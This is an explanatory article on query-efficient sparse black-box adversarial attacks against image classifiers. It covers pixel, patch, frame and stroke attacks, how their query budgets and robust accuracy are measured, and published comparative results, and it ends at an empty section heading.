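# Query-efficient sparse black-box attacks on image classifiers and how to measure their query budgets

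## What a sparse black-box attack is and what it measures

An image classifier takes an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. It predicts the class with the highest score. Small, deliberate changes to the image can give a wrong class the highest score. The altered image is then an adversarial example, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines as an input designed to make a machine learning system go wrong. A sparse attack looks for adversarial examples that differ from the original image in only a few pixels. A black-box attack submits images to the classifier and uses only the outputs it returns.

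Some people run these attacks because they worry about real attackers. Others want to know how a model behaves in the worst case, which an attack deliberately searches for and random testing rarely reaches. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

The example from here on is a colour photograph of a cat, 32 pixels by 32, the image size in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes. It has 1,024 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers. For illustration, suppose the classifier returns a score of 4 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for each of the other eight classes. It then correctly predicts "cat", by a margin of one point.

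### Three ways to limit a change

Without a limit on the changes, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, which would prove nothing. Evaluators therefore choose a measure of distance and a largest permitted value. For a CIFAR-10 image, the perturbation $\delta$ is the list of 3,072 differences between the altered image and the original. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of $\delta$ is the largest absolute difference. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of $\delta$, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The $\ell_0$ norm is the number of nonzero differences. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) sets the CIFAR-10 limits at 8/255 for the $\ell_\infty$ norm and 0.5 for the $\ell_2$ norm.

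The three measures can give very different comparisons of the same two changes to the cat image. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 is barely noticeable and has a Euclidean length of about 1.74. Turning a single black pixel white has almost the same Euclidean length, about 1.73, but the largest single difference is 1, some 32 times the $\ell_\infty$ limit. A limit of ten changed pixels would allow the white pixel but not the faint shift.

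An $\ell_0$ limit restricts how many pixels an attacker can change, but not how much each one changes. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) let the attacker change up to k pixels to any colours within the legal range of image values. The changes are usually visible, but the subject of the picture remains recognisable. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) point to physical counterparts such as broken pixels in an LED screen and stickers on a road sign. Limits based on any norm match real threats only loosely. Carlini and colleagues concede this but defend using such limits, arguing that a model which fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

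The $\ell_0$ limit also makes the attacker's problem harder to solve. The perturbations that satisfy an $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ limit form a convex set, so the average of any two also satisfies the limit. The $\ell_0$ limit lacks this property, because averaging two ten-pixel changes that touch different pixels gives a change that touches twenty. Zhong and Liu attribute the poor performance of ordinary gradient methods on sparse problems to this lack of convexity. There are also about $3 \times 10^{23}$ ways to pick ten pixels out of 1,024, even before choosing their colours. *BRUSLEATTACK* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) describes the problem as NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in reasonable time, so practical attacks rely on searches that can miss a solution.

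### Counting pixels and counting colour channels

The pixel budget, k, is the largest number of pixels an attack may change. By Zhong and Liu's convention, a pixel counts as changed if any of its colour channels changes. Sparsity is the number of changed pixels divided by the total number of pixels in the image, so interpreting it requires knowing the image size. In *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a sparsity of 1% on CIFAR-10 corresponds to 10 pixels, while 0.2% on ImageNet corresponds to 100 because ImageNet's images are much larger.

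Some papers count channel values instead, so each of the 3,072 numbers in the cat picture is a separate item, and changing one pixel from black to white counts as three changes. The same k is then a much tighter limit, because 24 pixels contain 72 channel values. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce and colleagues ran both versions of their attack on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with k set to 24. The network's error on test images was 81.0% when k counted pixels and 38.3% when it counted channel values. They describe the two settings as different threat models that are not directly comparable.

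Converting between pixel counts and channel-value counts requires an assumption about how many channels change in each altered pixel. *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) counts channel values and gives the conversion for when every altered pixel changes in all its channels. For a colour image, the channel count is then three times the pixel count, and the sparsity is the same by either measure. If the attack can alter single channels, the two sparsities can differ. One per cent of the cat image's channel values is 30 numbers, which could fill ten pixels or be spread across 30 pixels, giving a pixel sparsity of 2.9% in the second case.

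### What the attacker sees, and what counts as success

A threat model states what the attacker wants, may do and knows. The pixel budget covers what the attacker may do. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. These show how to move each input value to change the scores fastest. A black-box attacker has neither the model nor its gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) notes that researchers have used "white-box" and "black-box" for several slightly different settings, so a careful report also states what the classifier returns.

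In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the score for each class. In a label-only attack, also called decision-based or hard-label, the attacker sees only the predicted class. Suppose the attacker changes ten pixels of the cat image, and the score for "cat" falls from 4 to 3.6 while "dog" rises from 3 to 3.2. A score-based attacker can tell that the change helped, but a label-only attacker still sees only "cat". Vo and colleagues therefore expect score-based attacks to need fewer queries.

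Commercial services can fall between the two. When Vo and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, it returned an incomplete list of scores whose length varied with the image, and the scores were neither probabilities nor raw network outputs. They handled this by using the difference between the scores of the top label and the label they wanted.

Some black-box attacks use no feedback from the target model. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) divides the field into query-based attacks and transfer-based attacks, in which the attacker builds the adversarial example on a substitute model and hopes it also works on the target. Query counts matter for query-based attacks.

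An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only when it predicts a specific class the attacker chose beforehand. If the classifier labels an image of a cat as "dog", an untargeted attack has succeeded, but an attack targeting "frog" must continue.

### The attack as a minimisation

All of this fits into one optimisation problem. Let $x$ be the original image, $f$ the classifier and $L$ a loss, a number that gets smaller as the attack gets closer to its goal. The attacker tries to solve

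$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_0 \le k, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^{h \times w \times c},$$

where $h$, $w$ and $c$ are the height, width and number of colour channels, and $\|\delta\|_0$ counts changed pixels. The second condition keeps every value within the legal range. A query is one image that the attacker submits and the classifier answers, and the query budget, N, is the largest number of queries the attack may spend on one image. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) builds that budget into the definition of a score-based attack: the run fails if the queries run out before an adversarial example turns up.

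For untargeted attacks the usual loss is the margin, the score of the correct class $y$ minus the highest other score:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = f_y(x+\delta) - \max_{r \ne y} f_r(x+\delta).$$

When this quantity is below zero, another class has the highest score and the attack has succeeded. Other papers reverse its sign and call it the CW loss.

For targeted attacks, Croce and colleagues in *Sparse-RS* use the cross-entropy of the target class $t$, and Vo and colleagues follow them:

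$$L_{\text{CE}} = -f_t(x+\delta) + \log \sum_{r} e^{f_r(x+\delta)}.$$

This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the target, after the softmax formula turns scores into probabilities. Here are both losses for the cat, with "dog" as the target and the other eight scores still at 0.

| State of the image | Cat score | Dog score | Margin | Cross-entropy towards "dog" |
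|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.42 |
| Ten pixels changed | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 1.04 |
| A better choice of ten | 3.1 | 3.3 | −0.2 | 0.75 |

Both losses fall as the attack progresses, but only the margin has a fixed value that marks success. A cross-entropy of 0.75 means a probability of about 47% for "dog". The attack succeeds here because "cat" has a lower probability, but it would fail on an image where "cat" still held 50%. A targeted attack that uses cross-entropy therefore has to check the predicted class as well as the loss.

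### From broken images to robust accuracy

One successful attack proves little about a model, so evaluators attack many images and report the share on which the attack succeeds. Suppose a model correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 test images, and an attack with k = 10 and N = 10,000 succeeds on 720 of those 900. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack succeeds. There is no point in attacking images the model already gets wrong, so the rate is 720 out of 900, or 80%. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly both without and under attack, here 180 out of 1,000, or 18%. Robust error is the remaining 82%, which includes the 100 images the model misclassified without an attack.

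Attack success rate can mislead when comparing models because its denominator is the number of images each model classifies correctly. Suppose a second model classifies only 600 of the 1,000 images correctly and the attack breaks 420 of them. The success rate is 70%, so this model looks more robust than the first, at 80%. But 180 images survive in both cases, so both models have a robust accuracy of 18%. *Sparse-RS* uses success rate to compare the query efficiency of attacks and robust error to assess models.

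This attack failed to break the 180 surviving images, but a ten-pixel change that fools the model may exist for many of them. *RobustBench* explains that computing the true robust accuracy is intractable in general. An attack gives only an upper bound, and a better attack gives a tighter one. Methods that prove robustness give a lower bound, which is often far below the true figure. The 18% therefore means "at most 18%, for changes of up to ten pixels". This caveat still applies if real attackers have only 10,000 queries, because a better attack might have broken more images with the same number.

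Adversarial training is the best-known way to raise robust accuracy. At each training step, an attack looks for perturbations that increase the model's loss on the current batch of images, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those perturbed images. The attack runs at every step, so it must be fast as well as strong.

AutoAttack is a standard test for models claimed to be robust under $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ limits. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it as a combination of three gradient-based attacks and one black-box attack, Square Attack, which is allowed 5,000 queries. In tests on more than 50 published classifiers, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was nearly always lower than originally reported, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded 10%.

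RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack and offers many of them for download. When it was published in 2021, it covered $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ limits and common image corruptions, such as those a camera might produce, but had no leaderboard for pixel budgets.

### Why queries are limited

An attacker querying someone else's service may have to pay for each request and may face a cap on requests per account. Thousands of near-copies of one image could also be noticed in the service's logs. *STROKE* (2026) describes query efficiency as often the main bottleneck for an attacker who can only query a deployed classifier. In their attack on Google Cloud Vision, Vo and colleagues allowed 5,000 queries per image and changes to about 250 pixels. Their method produced a targeted adversarial example for every image they showed, while Sparse-RS,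 an earlier attack based on random search, failed on four. The demonstration used too few images to give a useful success rate, but it shows that budgets of this size can be enough against a commercial system.

For an evaluator with a copy of the model, the limit is computing time. Each query requires a forward pass, which is one run of the image through the network, and Croce and colleagues report that everything else in Sparse-RS takes little computation by comparison. Testing a thousand images at 10,000 queries each can take ten million forward passes. Some older sparse attacks need far more queries per image. CornerSearch, for example, uses eight queries per pixel in its opening phase alone, or about 400,000 for an ImageNet picture. Croce and colleagues had to allow it 600,000 queries per image and tested it on 100 images, compared with 500 for the attacks that needed fewer queries.

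However, a high query count should not be taken as evidence of robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* makes the same argument about time: one defence is no more robust than another if the only difference is that adversarial examples take ten seconds to generate against it instead of one.

### Why evaluators use black-box attacks on models they own

Gradient masking is the standard reason to use a black-box attack even when the model's weights are available and gradients can be computed. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) uses the term for models that lack useful gradients, whether by design or by accident, because the gradients are missing, tiny or noisy. Such a model can defeat a gradient attack and still have many adversarial examples.

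Croce and Hein give an example of a gradient attack that fails for an almost trivial reason. When a classifier is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. On one published CIFAR-10 model, this happened for nearly every input value, and the usual gradient attack failed. Dividing all the scores by a constant made the attack work without changing any of the model's decisions. An attack that only checks whether one margin is smaller than another would not have needed this rescaling.

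Carlini and colleagues compare black-box attacks with gradient attacks as a diagnostic. Gradient attacks have more information and should nearly always do better, so if a black-box attack does better, something is probably wrong with the gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) relies on the same expectation. In *RobustBench*, Croce and colleagues found a model on which Square Attack cut robust accuracy by more than 10% after the gradient attacks had finished. Giving Square Attack 30 random starts instead of one then lowered robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

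The diagnostic is less reliable with a pixel budget, because gradient attacks can do worse than black-box attacks for another reason. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce and colleagues tested an undefended ImageNet network with k set to 50. Their black-box attack produced a robust error of 98.2%, compared with 87.0% for PGD₀, a gradient attack that they had adapted to pixel budgets. They attribute the weakness of such methods to the discrete structure of the $\ell_0$ problem, which is poorly suited to continuous optimisation.

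Newer gradient attacks have narrowed the gap but not closed it everywhere. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares Sparse-RS with sPGD, the gradient attack of Zhong and Liu. On two CIFAR-10 models adversarially trained against sPGD, sPGD failed on 75–84% of images and Sparse-RS on 35–61%. On an ImageNet XCiT model, with 50 pixels, sPGD was the stronger attack, failing on 30.5% of images while Sparse-RS failed on 40.3%. Running only the weaker attack would have overstated robust accuracy by about ten points on the XCiT model and by more on the other two.

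## Random search over pixels, patches and frames

The early sparse black-box attacks aimed to change as few pixels as possible and used queries freely. The one-pixel attack changes only one pixel (k = 1). *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* classifies it as an evolutionary search, a method that keeps a population of candidate changes, makes new candidates by altering and combining old ones, and discards those that score worst. Scoring each candidate takes one query, and each generation must be scored before the next can be made.

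An attacker who can change only one pixel could also try nearly every possible change. Suppose the new colour must be a corner of the colour cube, where red, green and blue are each 0 or 1. The eight corners are black, white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta and yellow, so the 32-by-32 cat photograph from the previous section has 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 possible one-pixel changes.

*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced CornerSearch, an attack built on this exhaustive test. Its first phase submits every one-pixel change and ranks the changes by how far each moves the scores towards a wrong class, with one ranking for each wrong class and one for "any wrong class". If a single pixel changes the prediction, the attack stops.

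Usually one pixel is not enough, so the second phase combines several changes from the top n places of a ranking. It draws them at random, with a bias towards the top. The chance of drawing the change in place i is

$$P(i) = \frac{2n - 2i + 1}{n^2}.$$

With n = 100, the first place has a 1.99% chance and the last a 0.01% chance. CornerSearch tries pairs first, then triples, and so on up to a limit. No candidate depends on the result of an earlier one, so a computer can evaluate them in large batches, and an unlucky early choice cannot trap the search. Croce and Hein give both as advantages over step-by-step methods.

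CornerSearch needs many queries. Its first phase uses 401,408 on an ImageNet picture, and its second phase tests one candidate for each class in every round. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the 200 rounds that Croce and colleagues later allowed added another 200,000 queries. The second phase also doesn't use the results of earlier candidates to choose new ones. If a combination of 20 pixels almost succeeds, CornerSearch discards it and draws another from the same ranking.

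### One step of Sparse-RS at a time

Sparse-RS does the reverse. It skips the survey of single pixels, starts from a random guess and improves that guess one query at a time. The underlying method, random search, is a standard way to optimise without derivatives, and Croce and colleagues cite a 1963 paper for it. They call the version for scattered pixels $\ell_0$-RS. It works as follows:

1. Choose k pixels at random, set each to a random corner of the colour cube, and query the classifier.
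2. Choose some of the changed pixels at random and restore their original colours.
3. Choose the same number of unchanged pixels at random and set each to a random corner.
4. Query the classifier. If the loss is lower than before, keep the new image. Otherwise go back to the old one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack succeeds or the queries run out.

In the cat example, with k = 10 and N = 10,000, the current ten pixels might give "cat" a score of 3.6 and "dog" 3.2, a margin of 0.4. Early in the run, Sparse-RS swaps 15% of its ten pixels, or 1.5, which rounds to two. It picks two of the ten at random, say a red one in row 8 and a white one in row 25, and restores their original colours. It then picks two of the 1,014 pixels it had not changed and sets the colour of each with three coin flips. Flips of 0, 1, 1 make the first one cyan, and 0, 0, 0 make the second one black. The other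 eight changed pixels stay as they are.

The classifier now returns 3.7 for "cat" and 3.1 for "dog". The margin has risen to 0.6, so Sparse-RS discards the swap and returns to the image with a margin of 0.4. It keeps no record of the failed swap and could draw it again. Suppose the next random swap gives 3.4 and 3.2. The margin improves to 0.2, so later swaps start from this image. Each attempt uses one query, whether or not it helps. The run ends when the margin falls below zero.

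Sparse-RS always uses its whole pixel budget, even if three pixels would do, so its result is poor evidence of how few pixels the attack needed. It also gives every new pixel an extreme colour, because Croce and colleagues expect larger changes to reach an adversarial example sooner. Restricting the colours makes the search smaller, but ten pixels with eight possible colours each still allow about a billion colourings for every choice of positions. A pixel keeps its colour while it stays in the current set, so the search can correct a bad colour only by removing the pixel and later adding it back with a different one.

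Croce and colleagues count colour channels instead of pixels by treating the picture as a greyscale image with three times as many pixels and running the same procedure.

The swaps get smaller as the run goes on. In the ImageNet setting with 10,000 queries, the share of pixels swapped falls in eight steps from 15% to 1.5%. For k = 50, that means eight pixels at first, four after 50 queries, two after 1,000 and one after 4,000. The schedule scales with the query budget, which matters when comparing runs with different budgets.

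The share of pixels swapped shrinks during the search because a large random swap can easily damage a good set. If 40 of the 50 changed pixels are already helping, a random swap of eight removes six or seven of them on average, and eight random replacements will rarely make up the loss. Croce and colleagues tested this on a VGG network by holding the share constant. Small constant swaps reached a high success rate but raised the median number of queries, especially for larger k. Large constant swaps succeeded on clearly fewer images. The starting share mattered less, and values from about a third of the one they used to a third above it worked about equally well.

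### Why keeping only improvements saves queries

A random swap is usually a bad one, so it may seem odd that this works at all. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the paper that introduces the gradient-based attack GRS, explains it with a small additive model. Let the image have d pixels, of which γ are "helpful". Each helpful pixel in the current set S lowers the margin by the same amount a, and all other pixels do nothing:

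$$m(S) = m_0 - a \times (\text{number of helpful pixels in } S).$$

The attack succeeds once S contains r helpful pixels. At each step, the search swaps one randomly chosen pixel and keeps the swap only if the margin falls.

Suppose S already contains j helpful pixels. A swap improves the margin only if it removes an unhelpful pixel and adds a helpful one, and the chance of that is

$$p_j = \frac{k-j}{k} \cdot \frac{\gamma-j}{d-k}.$$

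The average wait for the next helpful pixel is $1/p_j$ steps. In the paper's example, d = 1,024, k = 20, γ = 50 and r = 10. When no helpful pixels have been selected, the chance of progress at each step is 50/1,004, so the first one takes about 20 steps. The waits get longer because there are fewer unhelpful pixels left to remove and fewer helpful ones left to add. The tenth helpful pixel takes about 45 steps, and all ten together take about 300.

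Now compare an attack that moves from one set to the next without any information about which pixels help. It has to have all ten in the same set at the same moment. The chance that a given set succeeds is at most

$$\binom{20}{10}\left(\frac{50}{1024}\right)^{10} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-8},$$

or about one in 70 million. This is an upper bound, and a generous one. The exact chance of getting ten or more helpful pixels in a random draw of 20 is about one in 250 million. Greedy search avoids those odds because it finds the helpful pixels one by one and never gives one back.

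Croce and colleagues did much the same arithmetic for a linear classifier, in which each possible change has a fixed weight and the best attack picks the k changes with the lowest weights. Measuring every weight would take a number of queries proportional to the number of input values, and an ImageNet picture has 150,528 of those. They proved that greedy single swaps find k changes from among the best m in an expected number of queries below

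$$(d-k)\,k\,\frac{\ln k + 2}{m-k},$$

where d now counts input values. With k = 150, and with any change from the best tenth good enough, the bound is about 10,600. If the attacker insisted on the very best 150, greedy swaps would need about 37 million queries on average, and it would be far cheaper to measure every weight. So random search is efficient only when many different sets of pixels would fool the classifier.

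The figure of 300 steps depends on assumptions that a real network does not meet:

- All helpful pixels help equally, and the rest neither help nor hurt.
- A pixel's effect does not depend on which other pixels have changed.
- A helpful pixel gets the right colour as soon as it enters the set. Sparse-RS picks one of eight corners at random. If only one of them worked at each helpful pixel, the search would take roughly eight times as long, about 2,400 steps.
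- The search swaps one pixel at a time, whereas Sparse-RS often swaps several early in the run.

The second assumption hides the most important difference. When effects add up, an improving swap always exists until the attack succeeds, so greedy search cannot get stuck. In a real network, two pixels may help only when changed together, so greedy search can reach an image that no single swap improves and use up its remaining queries without improving it.

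Some evidence suggests that interactions are weak. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports how adding a pixel, removing one, and doing both as a swap changed the margin on 12 CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet models. The measurements were taken partway through a search, on 64 images per model that it had not yet broken. The sum of the two separate effects correlated with the effect of the swap at 0.95 to 1.00. This supports additivity for one swap from the current image, but does not test whether ten or twenty changes add up in the same way or whether pixels help equally.

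The same paper reports a more direct test, in which the rule was switched off and GRS accepted every proposed swap, good or bad. On an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 with k = 50, the share of images still classified correctly rose from 3.3% to 27.3%. Sparse-RS depends even more on the rule because it chooses swaps without the gradients that help guide GRS.

### The 2022 ImageNet results

Croce and colleagues tested Sparse-RS on a VGG-16 and a ResNet-50 with ordinary ImageNet training. They used 500 validation images of 224 by 224 pixels and allowed 10,000 queries per image. With k = 50, the attack could change 50 pixels, or about 0.1% of the image. The figures below give the robust error under each attack, where a higher figure means a stronger attack.

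| Attack, k = 50 | Access | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM | black-box | 30.3% | 29.0% |
| JSMA-CE | white-box | 42.6% | 39.6% |
| JSMA-CE, estimated gradients | black-box | 49.6% | 44.8% |
| PGD₀, estimated gradients | black-box | 61.4% | 51.8% |
| CornerSearch (600,000 queries, 100 images) | black-box | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| PGD₀ | white-box | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| Sparse-RS | black-box | 98.2% | 95.8% |

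The ADMM attack first looks for any successful change and then tries to reduce the number of pixels changed. JSMA-CE changes the pixels with the largest gradients. PGD₀ takes ordinary gradient steps and then limits the changes to k pixels. To run JSMA-CE and PGD₀ without access to gradients, Croce and colleagues estimated the gradients from pairs of queries, comparing the loss after adding a small random disturbance to the image with the loss after subtracting it. Each pair gives the slope along one random direction in a 150,528-dimensional space, so it is not surprising that these attacks made little progress with 10,000 queries.

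Sparse-RS was the only black-box attack in the comparison built for this exact task, changing a fixed number of pixels in large images with few queries. JSMA-CE did better with estimated gradients than with exact ones, which suggests that it used the exact ones poorly. The two versions also differ in that the white-box one builds up a single set of 50 pixels, while the black-box one tries a new set every ten queries, and Croce and colleagues did not count those tries as queries. CornerSearch fell well short of Sparse-RS even with a larger query limit, but it was designed to minimise the number of changed pixels.

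Most of the images were easy to attack. At k = 50 on VGG, Sparse-RS succeeded on 97.6% of the correctly classified images, with a mean of 737 queries and a median of 88. The 2.4% on which it failed count as 10,000 queries each and so add about 240 to the mean. At k = 150 it succeeded on every image, with a mean of 171 queries and a median of 25, so a random start and about two dozen swaps were enough for half the images. Good attacks are therefore hard to tell apart on an undefended network at k = 150.

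The success rate varied little between random seeds. When Croce and colleagues repeated the runs with ten seeds, its standard deviation at k = 50 was 0.4 percentage points on VGG and 0.7 on ResNet.

Targeted attacks needed many more queries. Croce and colleagues picked a random target class for each image and allowed up to 150 changed pixels and 100,000 queries. Sparse-RS succeeded on 98.2% of images on VGG and 95.6% on ResNet, with medians of 4,914 and 6,960 queries. White-box PGD₀ succeeded on 62.8% and 67.8%, and the attacks that estimated gradients succeeded on almost none. But when the limit was 150 channel values instead of 150 pixels, Sparse-RS succeeded less often than the white-box attack PDPGD on both VGG (90.8% against 92.8%) and ResNet (80.0% against 94.2%).

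They also attacked ABS and Binary ABS, two classifiers of handwritten digits designed to resist many kinds of attack. Both classify an image by fitting a generative model to it, which takes 50 steps of gradient descent repeated 1,000 times for each prediction. Computing gradients through this process takes too much computation, so evaluators had relied on black-box attacks. With k = 12, the designers' own attack had produced a robust error of 31% on ABS and 23% on Binary ABS. Five runs of Sparse-RS with 10,000 queries each raised these figures to 55% and 51%. CornerSearch reached only 29% and 28% with 50,000 queries, the same total, so the higher error came from a better search. The test used 100 images, but the gaps are too wide to be explained by the small sample.

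*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested Sparse-RS on a standard ImageNet ResNet-50, using 1,000 different images but the same k = 50 and 10,000 queries. Sparse-RS left 5.3% of images correctly classified, a robust error of 94.7%, close to the 95.8% reported in 2022. The newer gradient attack sPGD left only 3.7%, so the claim that Sparse-RS beats every white-box attack on undefended ImageNet models is out of date.

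### Patches: one square that can move

A patch attack represents a sticker better than scattered pixels do, because a sticker covers a connected area. The attacker may overwrite one square of the image with any content and choose the square's position. Croce and colleagues adapted their method to this case as Patch-RS, which searches over both position and content. Each query tests a change to only one of them.

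Patch-RS creates the initial patch content by painting 1,000 smaller squares of random size and corner colour on top of each other over a black square. Each content update then paints one more single-colour square at a random place inside the patch. On a 20-by-20 patch, these squares shrink from about 13 pixels wide to one pixel. In the last phase, the updates change single colour channels.

Every fifth query shifts the whole patch by a random distance. At the start of the run, the shift can be up to three quarters of the image's width in each direction, and this limit falls steadily to zero by the end. As before, the attack keeps a change only if the loss falls. Croce and colleagues tried other ratios of position updates to content updates, and the attack did clearly worse when most queries changed the position. With nine position updates for each content update, success on VGG dropped from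 87.8% to 76.8%.

Patch-RS was compared with TPA, which uses reinforcement learning to place patches from a ready-made dictionary, and with LOAP, a gradient attack that here used estimated gradients. With a 20-by-20 patch and 10,000 queries, Patch-RS succeeded on 87.8% of images on VGG and 79.5% on ResNet, compared with 46.1% and 49.0% for TPA and 55.1% and 40.6% for LOAP. Most of this lead does not depend on how Patch-RS paints the patch. When Croce and colleagues used the general-purpose Square Attack to fill the patch and moved the patch in the same way, the success rates were 85.6% and 78.5%.

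Patch-RS did not beat LOAP with exact gradients, which had success rates of 98.3% and 82.2%. The gap was wider for targeted attacks with a 40-by-40 patch and 50,000 queries, where Patch-RS reached 72.7% and 55.6% and LOAP reached 99.4% and 94.8%. This fits the explanation for why gradient methods are weak on scattered pixels, because once a patch's position is fixed, the only remaining constraint is the legal range of colours, which is a convex set and suits gradient steps well.

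Croce and colleagues also searched for universal patches, which should make a classifier assign any image to a chosen class wherever the patch is placed. The search scores each candidate patch on a batch of 30 training images at random positions, and replaces the images and positions every 10,000 iterations to avoid overfitting to one batch. They tested each final patch on 500 unseen images, at 100 positions per image. Averaged over ten target classes, 50-by-50 patches from Patch-RS succeeded 70.8% of the time on VGG and 30.4% on ResNet. Patches they made using one network's gradients reached at most 3.3% on the other network.

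The paper gives the budget for these universal patches as 100,000 queries, but it counts each iteration as one query, and each iteration submits 30 images. The search for a single patch therefore takes three million queries. This large budget is easier to accept because an attacker runs the search once and can then use the patch on any number of images.

### Frames: the position is fixed

A frame attack may change only the pixels along the image's border. A frame two pixels wide on a 224-by-224 image contains 1,776 pixels, or 3.5% of the image, and usually leaves the main object untouched. Because the frame's position is fixed, the attack searches only over colours.

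The frame is so narrow that a square painted entirely inside it can be at most two pixels wide, which lets the search change very little at a time. Croce and colleagues' version for this case, Frame-RS, lets the squares extend past the edge of the frame and changes only the part that overlaps it. A single update can then recolour a long strip of the border. The squares shrink to one pixel during the first half of the run, and the final updates again change single channels.

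This made a larger difference than the special design for patches. With a two-pixel frame and 10,000 queries, Frame-RS succeeded on 90.2% of images on VGG and 94.0% on ResNet, while Square Attack with squares confined to the frame reached 77.8% and 80.7%. Attacks using exact gradients succeeded on every image on both networks. They also did so in the targeted setting with a three-pixel frame, where Frame-RS with 50,000 queries reached 65.7% on VGG and 88.0% on ResNet.

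The next table compares the shapes for untargeted attacks on the same two networks, all with a limit of 10,000 queries. The figures in brackets are the mean and median number of queries.

| What the attack may change | Pixels | Share of image | Success on VGG | Success on ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels, k = 50 | 50 | 0.1% | 97.6% (737; 88) | 94.6% (1,176; 150) |
| Scattered pixels, k = 150 | 150 | 0.3% | 100% (171; 25) | 100% (359; 49) |
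| Patch, 20 by 20 | 400 | 0.8% | 87.8% (2,160; 429) | 79.5% (2,808; 438) |
| Frame, 2 pixels wide | 1,776 | 3.5% | 90.2% (2,366; 763) | 94.0% (1,992; 588) |

Changing 50 pixels anywhere in the image fools classifiers more often than changing a 400-pixel square, and on VGG it takes about a third as many queries. The number of changed pixels therefore means little without their arrangement. A model with low robust error against 400-pixel patches could still fail badly against 50 scattered pixels. The reverse may also be possible, so an evaluator worried about stickers should test patches directly.

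### Strokes: several shapes at once

*STROKE* (the name of both the attack and the paper) falls between these cases. The attack covers parts of the image with thin rectangles, or strokes, each with its own position, angle and colour. In the main untargeted tests, each stroke is 24 pixels long and one or two pixels wide, so the result looks like a few coloured scratches.

The search has two phases. In the first, the attack proposes 25 random strokes, one query each, adds the best of them to the image, and repeats. Unlike Sparse-RS, it adds the best stroke even if all 25 raise the loss. In the second phase, it removes each stroke in turn and proposes 25 random replacements, accepting one only if it lowers the loss. The loss is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the clean image, rather than the margin.

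The second phase appears to matter most when the area setting is small. On a ResNet-50 with the setting at 1% of the image area, the attack succeeded on 64.0% of images when it stopped after adding strokes and 84.6% when it continued with replacements. At 2% the gain was smaller, from 95.6% to 99.4%. The comparison somewhat favors the second phase, because the version without it stopped early and left part of its 10,000 queries unused.

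The percentages of area are nominal, as the paper itself says. The attack processes a batch of images together and moves to the second phase when their average coverage reaches the threshold, or when it reaches a maximum number of strokes, so an individual image can exceed 2%. Images that break early receive no more strokes but still count in the average, which lets the difficult ones receive more. If 90% of a batch breaks at a coverage of 0.5%, the average reaches 2% only when the remaining images average 15.5%, unless the attack reaches the maximum number of strokes first. A pixel budget for each image would prevent this. Converting a STROKE success rate into one for a fixed k would require the coverage of each broken image.

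*STROKE* compares the attack with Patch-RS and with IMPACT, which uses evolutionary search to build several irregular patches. Most of the figures for these two come from the IMPACT paper. *STROKE* reruns one case, an untargeted attack on ResNet-50 at 2% with 10,000 queries, using the same images, hardware and query-counting rules for all three attacks.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Seconds per image |
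|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 |
| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |

The reruns also show how much copied figures can mislead. The IMPACT paper reports an average of 1,044 queries for this case, which would mean that STROKE needs about 24% fewer queries than IMPACT. In the matched rerun it needed 5% fewer, a difference of 43 queries. STROKE still has a large advantage in computing time, running about 100 times faster than IMPACT and 3.5 times faster than Patch-RS. Someone who owns the model and has to test thousands of images will care more about that speed than about the small difference in queries.

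For targeted attacks, STROKE can be compared only with the copied figures for IMPACT, and the results are mixed. At 2% and 10,000 queries, STROKE reached 80.0% on a VGG-16 against 35.4% for IMPACT, and 70.8% against 48.2% on a ViT-B/16, a transformer network. On ResNet-50, STROKE reached 43.0% against 57.8% for IMPACT.

The matched test did not include the version of Sparse-RS for scattered pixels. In 2022 that attack fooled a ResNet-50 on every image by changing 150 pixels, 0.3% of the picture, with a mean of 359 queries. The images differed from those in the matched test, and the trained weights may have too, but the gap is large enough to suggest that strokes are an inefficient way to fool a classifier when the attacker can change any pixels. Strokes make more sense as a test of scratches and similar marks, which scattered pixels do not resemble.

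## Score-based attacks that learn from earlier queries

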